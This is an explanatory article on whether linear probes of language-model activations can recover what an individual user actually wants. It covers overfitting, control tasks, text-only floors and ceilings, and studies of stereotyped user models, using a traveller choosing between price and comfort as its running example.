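# Checking Whether a Decoded Desire Matches What a Real Person Wants

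## The person, the text, the model and the probe

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As such a model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, some of which carry information about the person writing, such as her likely age, her education and what she seems to want. Researchers call this information the user model. To read it, they train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input and returns a label. A probe may return the label "wants a low price" even if the person doesn't want one, because the label could come from the wording of her message, from a stereotype the model learned in training, or from the way the researchers fitted the probe.

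The evidence on whether a decoded desire matches what a real person wants is mostly indirect, because most published studies decode demographic attributes or preferences pooled over many people. Few decode anything that one person wants. The demographic studies are still useful because they use the same method, and because researchers can verify a person's age more easily than what that person wants.

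### Activations and probes

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that adjust each one based on the text before it. The vector for "bat" may at first hold features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The numbers at a given layer and word position are the model's activations. Many of the units that produce them respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across all the units.

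A linear probe looks for a very simple pattern, a weighted sum. It multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *θ*, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ)

Here σ is the squeezing function. To train the probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, run them through the model, and use a fitting procedure to adjust the weights so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which Bürger and colleagues did this with true and false statements. Their classifier used the activations of layer 12 in Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and told truths from lies in a test set with 94% accuracy.

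Probes for user attributes are trained in the same way. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama 2 chat model. They found no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models write the conversations, playing users with assigned attributes. After the last message they appended "I think the gender of this user is" (or age, and so on) and recorded the activations at the final token, which are 5,120 numbers at each layer. They trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The best accuracies ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age. Each label was the attribute a language model had been told to play, rather than an attribute of a real person.

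The held-back portion matters because a probe with thousands of weights can fit the peculiarities of its training examples, which is called overfitting. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a probe could tell from activations alone which of two chatbot replies a person had said she preferred. An early version of the paper reported that a linear probe succeeded 84.5% of the time, but Kirin had tested the probe on rows derived from its own training pairs. With the pairs properly separated, the figure fell to 61.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even the corrected figure describes a tendency pooled over many raters, not the taste of any one of them.

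Accuracy is the share of cases in which the probe returns the right label. It means little without the base rate, which is how common each label is. If 80 of 100 travellers care most about price, a program that always answers "price" scores 80% without reading anything. Language models also have default assumptions. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that a model may assume a user is from the United States unless something suggests otherwise. They therefore kept only training examples in which the model's probability for the correct attribute rose above its default.

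For labels that are quantities, such as the sum a traveller would pay for extra legroom, researchers often use correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the two quantities rise together in a straight line. A probe that overestimates every traveller's sum by 50 euros still has a correlation of 1 with the true sums, so a high correlation can hide a systematic error. As Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*, any such score also has to be compared with a text-only floor, which is the score obtainable from the wording alone, and a ceiling set by what can be learned from the text.

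### From a want to a label

A traveller might write to a booking assistant, "Find me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Tuesday," because her employer reimburses only the cheapest fare. If she could choose freely, she would rank comfort first and price well below it.

The traveller wants something and writes a text, the model infers what she wants from the text, and the probe reads the model's activations and returns a label. Information can be lost or added at each step. In this case, most of the loss happens before the model runs, because she doesn't mention her employer's rule or her taste for comfort in the message. A model could still guess both from what it has learned about business travellers in general, but it would then be applying a stereotype that happened to fit her.

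What a model infers about a user also depends on which cue the text carries. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to say from a prompt whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. LLaMA-3.1 answered "Black" for 14.5% of the prompts that carried the cue in dialect, 4.7% to 11.2% of those that carried it in a name, and under 2% of those where only the context of a conversation hinted at it. The researchers questioned the models directly, without a probe, so the variation arose before a probe could add any. If inferences about a category as coarse as race depend this much on the cue, inferences about a preference for comfort over price probably do too, although the experiment did not test preferences.

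The label "price" can therefore match or fail to match what the traveller wants, what her text expresses, and what the model has inferred about her. She ranks comfort first, but her text expresses only a wish for a low fare. The model may also infer that she is short of money, which her text doesn't say and which isn't true. A study that reports a single accuracy has compared the probe with one of these targets, and readers need to know which.

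### A misread model and a misread person

A probe can misread the model. Suppose the traveller adds that her back has been hurting, and the model represents her wish for a comfortable seat. The probe may still return "price" if nearly every training message with the word "cheapest" carried that label. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ways to catch this fault in probes for truth. The probe should stay accurate when the phrasing or the subject changes. It should leave statements that are neither true nor false unclassified, since a probe that labels them true or false is probably responding to some irrelevant cue. Shifting the activations along the direction the probe has found should also change the model's output in a predictable way.

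All of this carries over to desires easily, but a further requirement from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) does not. The paper requires what researchers decode to be reasonably accurate on questions where they can expect the model to hold true beliefs. They can safely expect a model to know the capitals of countries, but not a stranger's private ranking of comfort and price. If the probe's label for that ranking is wrong, they can't tell whether the probe or the model was at fault.

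A reply that ignores what the sender wants is weak evidence that the model failed to register the want. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both messages in a pair ended with the same sentence, and only a preceding clause established which response the sender wanted. In a small Qwen model, a probe separated the two wants perfectly on phrasings that were not in its training data. Yet the model's ordinary replies respected the wish for recognition only 65% of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Three of the six models Kwon compared had this gap between the probe's results and the replies. The study is one of the few to probe for something a sender wants, but Kwon invented the wants, so no real sender held them.

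The other failure is that the model is wrong about the person, in which case even a perfect probe will reproduce the mistake. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used templates to simulate users who stated their gender and then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with another gender. Their probes decoded the wrong gender from Llama 3.1 up to 38.6% of the time. That result alone could be due to the probes, since the researchers trained them on the users' introductions and then applied them much later in the conversation. The evidence that the model itself was wrong is better for Gemma 2. When users asked for advice or a story in which gender mattered, its answers mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. A booking assistant could similarly wrongly infer from one request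 for a cheap ticket that the traveller is thrifty by nature.

These errors can also cancel out. Suppose a traveller would say she wants comfort, but the model registers "price" and a faulty probe returns "comfort". A researcher who checked the label only against her answer would count it as a success. The match with the person and the match with the model therefore need to be measured separately. Choi and colleagues measured both on real conversations, using a decoder, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The decoder agreed with the gender that users had stated in a survey 61% of the time. It agreed 73% of the time with the model's revealed belief, the gender implied by the model's answers to follow-up questions. The researchers were looking for this closer match with the model because they wanted to explain its behaviour, which follows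 from what it assumes, whether or not the assumption is true. The 61% figure is the relevant one for someone who hopes to learn what users want.

### Which label counts as the truth

Gender is comparatively easy to check because the survey asked for it, and age can be calculated from a date of birth. There is no official record of a person's desires, and they also change. The traveller might put comfort first on an overnight flight but not care about it on a fifty-minute one. She might change her ranking once she sees that the wider seat costs 400 euros. Next year she may have a different employer, and her back may have improved.

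Researchers therefore use substitutes for the truth. A self-report is a person's answer when asked what she wants. A choice is what she picks from the available options, and researchers infer a revealed preference from it. Invented or simulated people are users whom a language model plays, based on either a list of attributes or a real person's profile. These sources give different labels for the traveller.

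| Ground truth | How researchers obtain it | Label for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | An annotator reads her message | Price |
| Model's revealed belief | The model answers follow-up questions, such as which hotel would suit her | Price, if it suggests a budget hotel |
| Self-report | She ranks price and comfort in a survey | Comfort |
| Choice under the employer's rule | She books this flight | Price |
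| Choice without the rule | She books a holiday with her own money | Comfort, if she can afford it |
| Role-played user | A language model writes the message on instructions to play a thrifty traveller | Price, by instruction |
| Simulated respondent | A language model receives her profile and answers in her place | Depends on the profile and on the model's assumptions |

A probe that always returned "price" would score perfectly against several rows and zero against the survey. Which counts as ground truth depends on whether the study is about what the traveller wants for this task, with its constraints, or how she would rank things without them. On this trip she wants the cheapest ticket, because she would have to pay for any other herself. An assistant that detected her love of comfort and booked the wider seat would leave her with the bill. An assistant that planned her holiday around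 low fares would also serve her badly.

Even unconstrained choices show only part of what a person wants. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that humans care about far more than their actions can demonstrate, so a system has to predict most of their values from a small sample. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how a machine could learn human values, gives a reason. People value the actual state of the world, but they can act only on their estimate of it. If the traveller wants to arrive rested and picks a seat from a photograph, her choice shows only which photograph looked restful. The essay adds that a person may value the happiness of people she will never affect, and none of her choices can show that she does.

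### What depends on the check

A chatbot's model of its user can change what it states as fact. When Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about transport to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they changed its activations to represent the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. Because the researchers forced this change, the result does not show that asking for a cheap ticket would have the same effect. It does illustrate what could happen if a chatbot inferred that a traveller was poor when their employer only wanted to save money.

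Some researchers hope to use such internal representations for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding an advanced system's internal concept of a suitable target, possibly "user intention", and pointing the system's planning directly at it. The proposal assumes very good tools for reading the system's internals, and *the pointer resolution problem* objects that these tools would first have to identify the right concept robustly, and that the concept might be fuzzy. In the traveller's case, "what this user wants" could mean the request she typed, the purpose behind it or the ranking she would give if asked. A probe trained on labels based on the wording would most likely find the request. A system aimed at that representation would keep buying her the cheapest seat after she had left the employer who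 insisted on it.

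## What a probe score can show

Suppose researchers ask 530 people whether they put comfort or price first when they fly, then run each person's messages through a model the size of Llama-3-8B and record 4,096 activations per person. A linear probe can sort these people into the two groups without a mistake, but it could do the same if the researchers assigned the labels by coin toss. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the model represents what anyone wants.

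### Why a probe can fit any labels

If three points on a sheet of paper do not lie on one line and each is coloured red or blue, a straight line can always separate the red points from the blue ones. With four points this can fail. If one pair of opposite corners of a square is red and the other pair is blue, no straight line separates the two colours. Three is the largest number of points for which separation always works in two dimensions. In d dimensions that number is d + 1, provided the points are in general position, which for up to d + 1 points means that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others.

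A short calculation proves that d + 1 points are always separable. Write +1 for "comfort" and −1 for "price", call person i's label yᵢ, and look for weights θ and a constant b that satisfy, for every person,

θ₁xᵢ₁ + θ₂xᵢ₂ + … + θ_d xᵢ_d + b = yᵢ

Each person contributes one equation, and the unknowns are the d weights and the constant. General position makes the equations independent, so they have a solution for every choice of labels as long as they don't outnumber the unknowns. The survey gives 530 equations in 4,097 unknowns, so infinitely many probes fit the answers perfectly, and they make different predictions about people outside the survey.

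Scores on new people are more informative. A probe that fitted coin-toss labels will, on average, be right about half the time on people outside its training data. If the researchers train on 424 people and test on the other 106, the standard error of a worthless probe's accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 106), or about 4.9 percentage points. It will score between roughly 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so a score of 58% would be little evidence that a probe works.

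Because so many solutions fit, the fitting procedure also needs a way to choose among them. Regularisation provides one by penalising extreme solutions. Its most common form, L2 regularisation or weight decay, adds the term λ(θ₁² + … + θ_d²) to the error that the procedure minimises, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure then chooses a large weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Probes that output probabilities need a limit of this kind because, once a set of weights separates the labels, doubling every weight moves all the probabilities closer to the labels, so the weights would otherwise grow forever.

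### Random labels as a control

Regularisation makes memorising harder, but researchers still need to measure how much a probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to do this for probes of grammar. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and using that label wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

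| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first ELMo layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second ELMo layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large network is far better at memorising, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also help. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers to zero during training, mostly didn't help, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time.

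Two later papers questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task by returning the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a randomly initialised one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, contrary to the original idea that it depended on the probe alone.

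Selectivity is still used, but a highly selective probe may be reading a property that is only correlated with the target. Suppose older travellers tend to prefer comfort. A probe that reads age from the activations would do well on the comfort labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective without reading anything about comfort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

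### Splitting by person

Hewitt and Liang's probes could score well on random labels in held-out sentences because the same words appeared in the training sentences. People who contribute several conversations create the same problem. Suppose each of the 530 people supplies four conversations, and the researchers put a random 80% of all conversations into the training set. Each test conversation then has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the same person's other three is in the training set. A probe that recognised people by their spelling or their job could score close to 100%, even if each person's label were assigned at random.

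With real labels the leak is harder to notice. If three of the traveller's conversations are in the training set with the label "comfort", a probe can label the fourth correctly just from features that identify her. Overlap between training and test data also inflated the score of the first version of Kirin's preference probe. Putting all of a person's conversations on the same side of the split prevents this leak. Estimates of uncertainty should also treat each person, not each conversation, as the unit, because 2,120 conversations from 530 people contain less independent evidence than 2,120 conversations from 2,120 people.

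Researchers who don't study users take similar precautions. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed models as they judged who was to blame in short stories. They wrote many of the stories from templates covering eight types of scenario, such as a traffic accident, and always tested the probes for these stories on a type absent from the training data. They also trained separate probes for English and Chinese, so that no probe was trained on a story and tested on its translation.

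Grouping related examples prevents only the leaks that researchers think of. Garg tested how well the spelling of a name predicts facts about the thing named. With each creator's works grouped together, spelling explained only 16% of the variation in release dates for works of entertainment. With each building complex grouped together, it still explained 33% of the variation in location for places in New York City, probably because different complexes share borough names and numbers. Splitting the data by traveller would likewise leave colleagues who write under the same employer's travel rules on both sides of the split.

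### Choosing a layer

Researchers probing a model with 32 layers have 32 chances to find a good score. If they train a worthless probe at every layer, test each on the same 106 people and report the best score, they can expect it to be about 60% instead of 50%, assuming that chance errors at different layers are unrelated. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always makes the probe look better than it is. The usual solution is to divide the data three ways. When Garg probed a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, he used 60% of the games to fit the probes, 20% to choose the layer and the type of probe, and the remaining 20% to score the chosen probe once.

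The best-scoring layer may also be the wrong one to study. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, and that probes use this. In the traveller's case, an early layer might score highest because the word "cheapest" is still easy to read there, even if a later layer holds a better estimate of her priorities.

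### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even with all these precautions, a score may reflect little more than the wording, so Garg proposes a floor and a ceiling. He defines them in terms of R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a predictor accounts for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always returns the average.

Let T be the target, for example the sum a traveller would pay for extra legroom. Let O be some restricted information, such as word counts, and I everything the model received. The reference points are

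floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the sum across all travellers. Var(T | O) is the variance that remains among travellers whose messages have the same word counts, and E averages it over all possible counts. The floor is therefore the best R² that anyone could reach from O alone, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom. Garg then expresses a probe's score as the fraction of the headroom it recovers:

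U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of his worked examples comes from genetics. A probe on the activations of a model given single-cell gene activity data predicted a measure of how precisely each gene's activity could be estimated, with an R² of 0.81. Sequencing depth, a technical property of the measurements, predicted the same measure with an R² of 0.60 (the floor), and the full data allowed 0.97 (the ceiling). So U = (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.21 / 0.37 ≈ 0.57. In a second dataset the probe reached only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13 and the ceiling again 0.97, which gives U ≈ 0.52. The raw scores make the first result look much stronger, but both probes achieved about the same fraction of the possible improvement over the floor.

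A full list of the letter and word sequences in a message holds nearly the same information as the message. Garg's floor for language models therefore measures what a simple predictor can learn from those sequences using the probe's own training examples. Any score above the floor comes from the model's prior knowledge or its processing. A stronger text predictor would raise the floor and lower U.

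The ceiling is harder to find, and for language models Garg usually sets it to 1. This is reasonable for facts about cities, because anyone with enough knowledge can locate a city from its name. It is a poor assumption for desires, because a message rarely contains enough information to determine what its writer wants, and people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the floor is 0.30, a probe scores 0.45 and the true ceiling is 0.50. U is then 0.75, but a researcher who assumed a ceiling of 1 would report 0.21.

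U is also unreliable when the headroom is small. With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1, a probe score of 0.96 gives a U of 0.2. If the score falls or rises by 0.01, U becomes 0 or 0.4. Garg compares the raw scores instead in such cases, which include Chen and colleagues' probes for age and gender.

A probe can score below the floor even when the activations contain information that the word counts lack, because the activations may also be missing some of what the counts contain. To check, Garg trains a probe on both together. In the Othello model, a linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty scored 74.5%. A list of who had placed each disc, ignoring later flips, scored 76.8%, and the two combined scored 76.7%, so with these labels the activations added nothing. When he relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe scored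 98.6%. The model represented the board by whose disc was on each square, which the black and white labels missed. A probe for "price" against "comfort" could fail in the same way if the model represented the traveller's priorities in different terms.

In a study of desires, the choice of floor determines what the result means. A floor based on word counts tests whether the activations hold more information than the wording. If researchers add the person's age, job and country to the floor, they test whether the activations hold more than a stereotype could supply. Garg recommends reporting several floors, each including more information than the last.

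### How headroom vanishes

Garg proves that headroom can disappear in two ways, both involving a hidden variable Z that the model would have to infer. Here, Z is the traveller's taste for comfort.

In the first, weak target sensitivity, the target hardly depends on Z. Suppose employers pay fares up to a cap, every request states the cap, and the target is the fare each traveller wants. Taste barely matters, because nearly everyone wants a ticket close to the cap. The headroom is at most E[L² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T), where L is the most that one step on a comfort scale can change the wanted fare. If L is 5 euros, taste has a variance of 4 and fares have a variance of 10,000, the headroom is at most 25 × 4 / 10,000, or 0.01, so the floor is close to the ceiling. A probe could therefore predict wanted fares very well even if it contained no information about anyone's taste.

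In the second case, weak identification, the target depends on Z but the text doesn't reveal Z. Suppose the target is what each traveller would spend on a holiday flight, and the only text is a request for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Tuesday. Taste strongly affects the target, but nobody can infer it from the message. The headroom is now at most M² × MI / (2 Var(T)), where M is the largest difference that taste could make and MI is the information about taste, measured in nats, that the text adds to O. If M is 400 euros, MI is 0.01 and the variance is again 10,000, the headroom is at most 0.08. The ceiling is then so close to the floor that the probe will score badly however good the model is.

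A falling score can therefore mean that the data got worse. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies, which required them to infer how much the true effects differed from study to study. When he moved the models to noisier data, the ceiling for one internal quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but U rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² did not show that the models had stopped computing the quantity. Similarly, if a probe for desires did worse on terse users than on talkative ones, that would not show that the model understood terse users less well than their messages allowed.

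### Two people, one text

A probe score can show only so much about the sender because a model computes its activations only from its input. If two people send the same text in the same context, the activations are identical, and any probe returns the same label for both. Small numerical differences between computers may occur, but they carry no information about the sender.

Suppose 100 people send the Lisbon request word for word, and 70 of them care most about price while 30 care most about comfort. The best possible probe labels them all "price" and is wrong about 30. Reducing that error requires more input, such as earlier conversations, a stored profile or the answer to a follow-up question, rather than a larger model, a better layer or more training data. As Garg notes, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* had already concluded that no representation holds more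 information about a target than its input does.

This limit is easy to miss in real data because two long conversations are almost never identical. If one traveller adds "please" and the other doesn't, their activations differ, and a probe with thousands of weights can label both correctly in training by learning to associate "please" with comfort. That association won't help with the next traveller. The lack of identical conversations also makes the ceiling difficult to measure, because estimating it requires comparing the wants of several people who wrote the same thing.

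### Controls in practice

In a carefully checked study, Yu and colleagues probed five models for five properties of a character in a story, including whether she acted intentionally and whether she had a duty to prevent the harm. The labels describe fictional people, so the probes did not measure anything about a user. The researchers used L2 regularisation and reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two labels so that always guessing the more common label yields 50%. The probes for intention and duty scored close to 90% in the larger models.

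The researchers compared these results with three controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%, which makes a leak in the procedure unlikely. The second control, a random projection, replaced the thousands of activations with 64 random weighted sums. The original probes generally beat it, so a crude summary of the activations was not enough to match them. The third control, a text-only baseline, predicted the labels from the words of the story, giving more weight to rare words. In three of the models, the probes beat this baseline at most layers. The researchers do not claim this for the two smallest models, so the wording of the stories may explain much of the score in those models.

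Even in the three larger models, this floor may be too low. The lexical control used only the story, but the probes read the activations after the model had written out its reasoning, just before it gave its verdict. If the model had just written that the general knew nothing about the workers in the building, the activations could reflect that sentence. A lexical control that also used the words of the model's reasoning would set a stricter floor. The same applies to a probe that reads a user's desire after a chatbot has begun its reply.

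### Decodable information and used information

A score well above the floor shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In *Beyond Decodability*, by Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures don't show which of the two shapes the activations more. Shen and colleagues therefore predict the activations from a list of features, then remove one feature at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. The same method could show whether a traveller's stated wish for comfort accounts for anything in the activations that age and income do not. The result would still be a correlation, as Shen and colleagues say of their own method.

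Researchers have to intervene to find out whether information in a model affects its behaviour. Yu and colleagues took the direction a probe had found for a property and removed most of what it shared with the directions for the other properties. They then added a small multiple of the resulting direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, just before the model gave its verdict. For example, strengthening "intention" should make the model assign more blame. They compared the resulting verdict with the verdicts the model gave without an edit, after an edit of equal size in a random direction, and after an edit along a direction learned from shuffled labels. The random edit matters because any disturbance might change an answer.

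They tested 50 settings at each layer, each a combination of model, question type and property. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of the 50 passed all three comparisons. At the final layer only nine did, although the properties remained easy to decode in the later layers. Information can therefore be easy to decode at a layer where changing it rarely affects the answer. Kwon's gap between what a probe decoded and what the model replied may have a similar cause, though comparing scores with replies can't establish it.

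Even a successful intervention shows only that a direction can change the output, not that the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes. A strong intervention may also create activations that no ordinary text would produce. Nor can an intervention confirm that the model is right about what a person wants. If pushing the activations towards "comfort" made a booking assistant offer wider seats, it would offer them both to a traveller with a bad back and to one who would never pay for a wider seat.

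## Tests on invented people

Inventing a user is the easiest way to get a label for one. The author decides who is speaking and what that person wants, so the label is certain. But the author also writes the text with the label in mind, which makes it less clear what a probe has learned when it recovers the label.

### Users played by language models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat generated the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues used. The models' instructions were to make each conversation reflect the user's assigned attribute and, in most versions, to be creative about the topic. Some of the instructions for education added that the user might mention a diploma or degree. The resulting 13,900 conversations covered four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three social classes. The researchers dropped a non-binary category, partly because gender identity was confused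 with sexual orientation in the conversations and the resulting probes.

To check the conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4 to guess the user's attribute. Its guesses matched the assigned label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. They report no figure for education because GPT-4 could not determine it reliably unless the user stated it. The matches show that GPT-4 recognises how the other two models portray a woman or a poor person. All three models may share the same stereotypes, so the check does not show that real women or poor people write this way.

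The reading probes rely on the added words "I think the gender of this user is". The researchers also trained control probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, without any added words. The control probes were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%, but they better test whether the model has a user model before being prompted for one. The added words prompt the model to work out the user's gender, so a reading probe may detect an answer that the model produced only because of the prompt.

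Probes also did better than asking the chatbot directly. When the researchers asked it for the user's gender, it answered correctly only 10% of the time, mainly because it usually declined to guess. Its accuracy rose to 86% when they made it complete the sentence they used for the reading probes. In one example, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it.

To test whether the directions found by the probes affect the chatbot's answers, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with its activations pushed towards opposite groups, for example older adults and adolescents. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the groups, a task where guessing would succeed half the time. It was correct for 93% to 100% of the questions with the control probes' directions,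 and for 80% to 93% with the reading probes'. A stronger push towards high socioeconomic status also made the chatbot recommend more expensive cars and apartments.

These directions clearly influence the answers, but GPT-4 judged only which answer was more targeted at a group, so a chatbot could score well by giving stereotyped advice. The test included no real women who could say whether they wanted the suggested hairstyle.

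### What the wording gives away

Garg reanalysed the released conversations without a language model. His classifier counted words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters, and gave more weight to the rarer ones. This text-only baseline was almost as accurate as the published probes, or more accurate.

| Attribute | Text-only floor, % (95% interval) | Reading probe, % | Control probe, % |
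|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 (97–99) | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 92 (89–94) | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 97 (96–98) | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 96 (95–98) | 97 | 95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's range of uncertainty, and every control probe scores below the floor's point estimate. There is so little room above the floor that the scores can't show whether the activations add any information beyond the wording. The floor was about as high, at 91% to 98%, when Garg used only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues are in what the invented user writes and not only in the chatbot's replies.

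This weakens an argument that Chen and colleagues made for their probes. Accuracy generally rose with layer depth, and they took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But information from earlier words takes several layers to reach the last position, so accuracy there could rise with depth even if only traces of the wording reached it.

Oddly, Garg's word-count classifier reached 97% on education, an attribute that GPT-4 could not reliably judge. The classifier had trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas GPT-4 had seen none, so it may have learned how the two models write when told to play someone with little schooling, including habits that an outside reader would not connect with schooling.

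Garg checked for such habits by training the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing it on Llama's. The released data had no Llama conversations about education, so he could do this for only three attributes.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Age, % | Gender, % | Socioeconomic status, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama | Llama | 93 | 77 | 97 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama | 88 | 76 | 90 |

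Garg concludes from the fall in accuracy to between 76% and 90% that the classifier relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. His figures support this best for socioeconomic status, where changing the training data lowered accuracy on Llama's conversations from 97% to 90%. For gender, training the classifier on Llama's own conversations hardly improved its accuracy, so most of the fall seems to come from weaker cues in those conversations.

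Neither study reports how accurate a probe trained on one model's conversations is on the other's, which is the obvious next test. A similar comparison was informative for probes of truth. Garg trained a word-count classifier on true and false statements about which of two numbers was larger or smaller, then tested it on statements about Spanish translations. It scored 49%, no better than chance. Published probes trained on the same number statements scored 97% on the translations, so the activations contained information about truth that the wording of the training examples could not provide. If a probe for age or class stayed accurate on the other model's conversations while a word-count classifier became less accurate, that would be comparable evidence for a user model.

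Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model. A word counter is equally accurate, so the scores don't require a user model. But a model that did represent its user's age would presumably infer it from the same obvious cues, and a probe that read this representation would get the same score.

He adds that a proper test needs conversations in which the wording does not cue the attribute. No conversation can literally meet this requirement, because a model can infer something about a user only from its input. Researchers can instead use cues that never appeared in the probe's training data, so that only the language model's own knowledge connects them with the attribute.

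### Real people and the same probes

Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on real people. Nineteen participants used a version of the chatbot with a dashboard that showed the probes' readings. They asked it for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, and the researchers compared the readings with the age, gender and education that the participants reported. After six turns, the readings were right 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask for socioeconomic status, so they never checked that reading against a real person.

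Despite the 78% figure, the study gives little reason to think that the probes could tell these participants apart. All 19 had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a program that always returned "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time across the whole group. The comparison is rough because not every conversation lasted six turns.

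The errors followed stereotypes. The readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, averaged over all turns. The dashboard classified one woman as male after she wrote that she didn't own any dresses, and another after she mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between men and women may be due to chance, given how few participants there were.

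A label can be wrong because the probe misreads the model or because the model is wrong about the user. In one man's case, the dashboard showed him as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The probe's reading matched the chatbot's behaviour, so the mistake was probably the model's. The researchers saw this several times.

A larger test used comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender other researchers had taken from the tags users display beside their names. Chen and colleagues gave the chatbot five comments from each user and applied the probes without retraining them. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 85%, and the control probe 70%. This is their best evidence that probes trained on invented people can work on real writers. But it covers only gender, and they don't report how well a classifier using only the text would have done. Some users may have mentioned a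 husband or a pregnancy, so simple word counts might have scored well too.

### Cues that the probe never saw

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on 2,500 prompts in which invented users stated their gender, race and class outright, as male or female, Black or white, and rich or poor. Each prompt also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to separate the user from other people. They then tested the probes on users who gave only a name, an occupation or a preference.

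A word-count classifier trained on those prompts would learn that "I'm a woman" means female, but almost nothing about nurses or welders. If a probe returns "female" for a nurse, the association most likely comes from the language model. The study is therefore better evidence for a user model than the scores on role-played conversations, even though its users are just as artificial.

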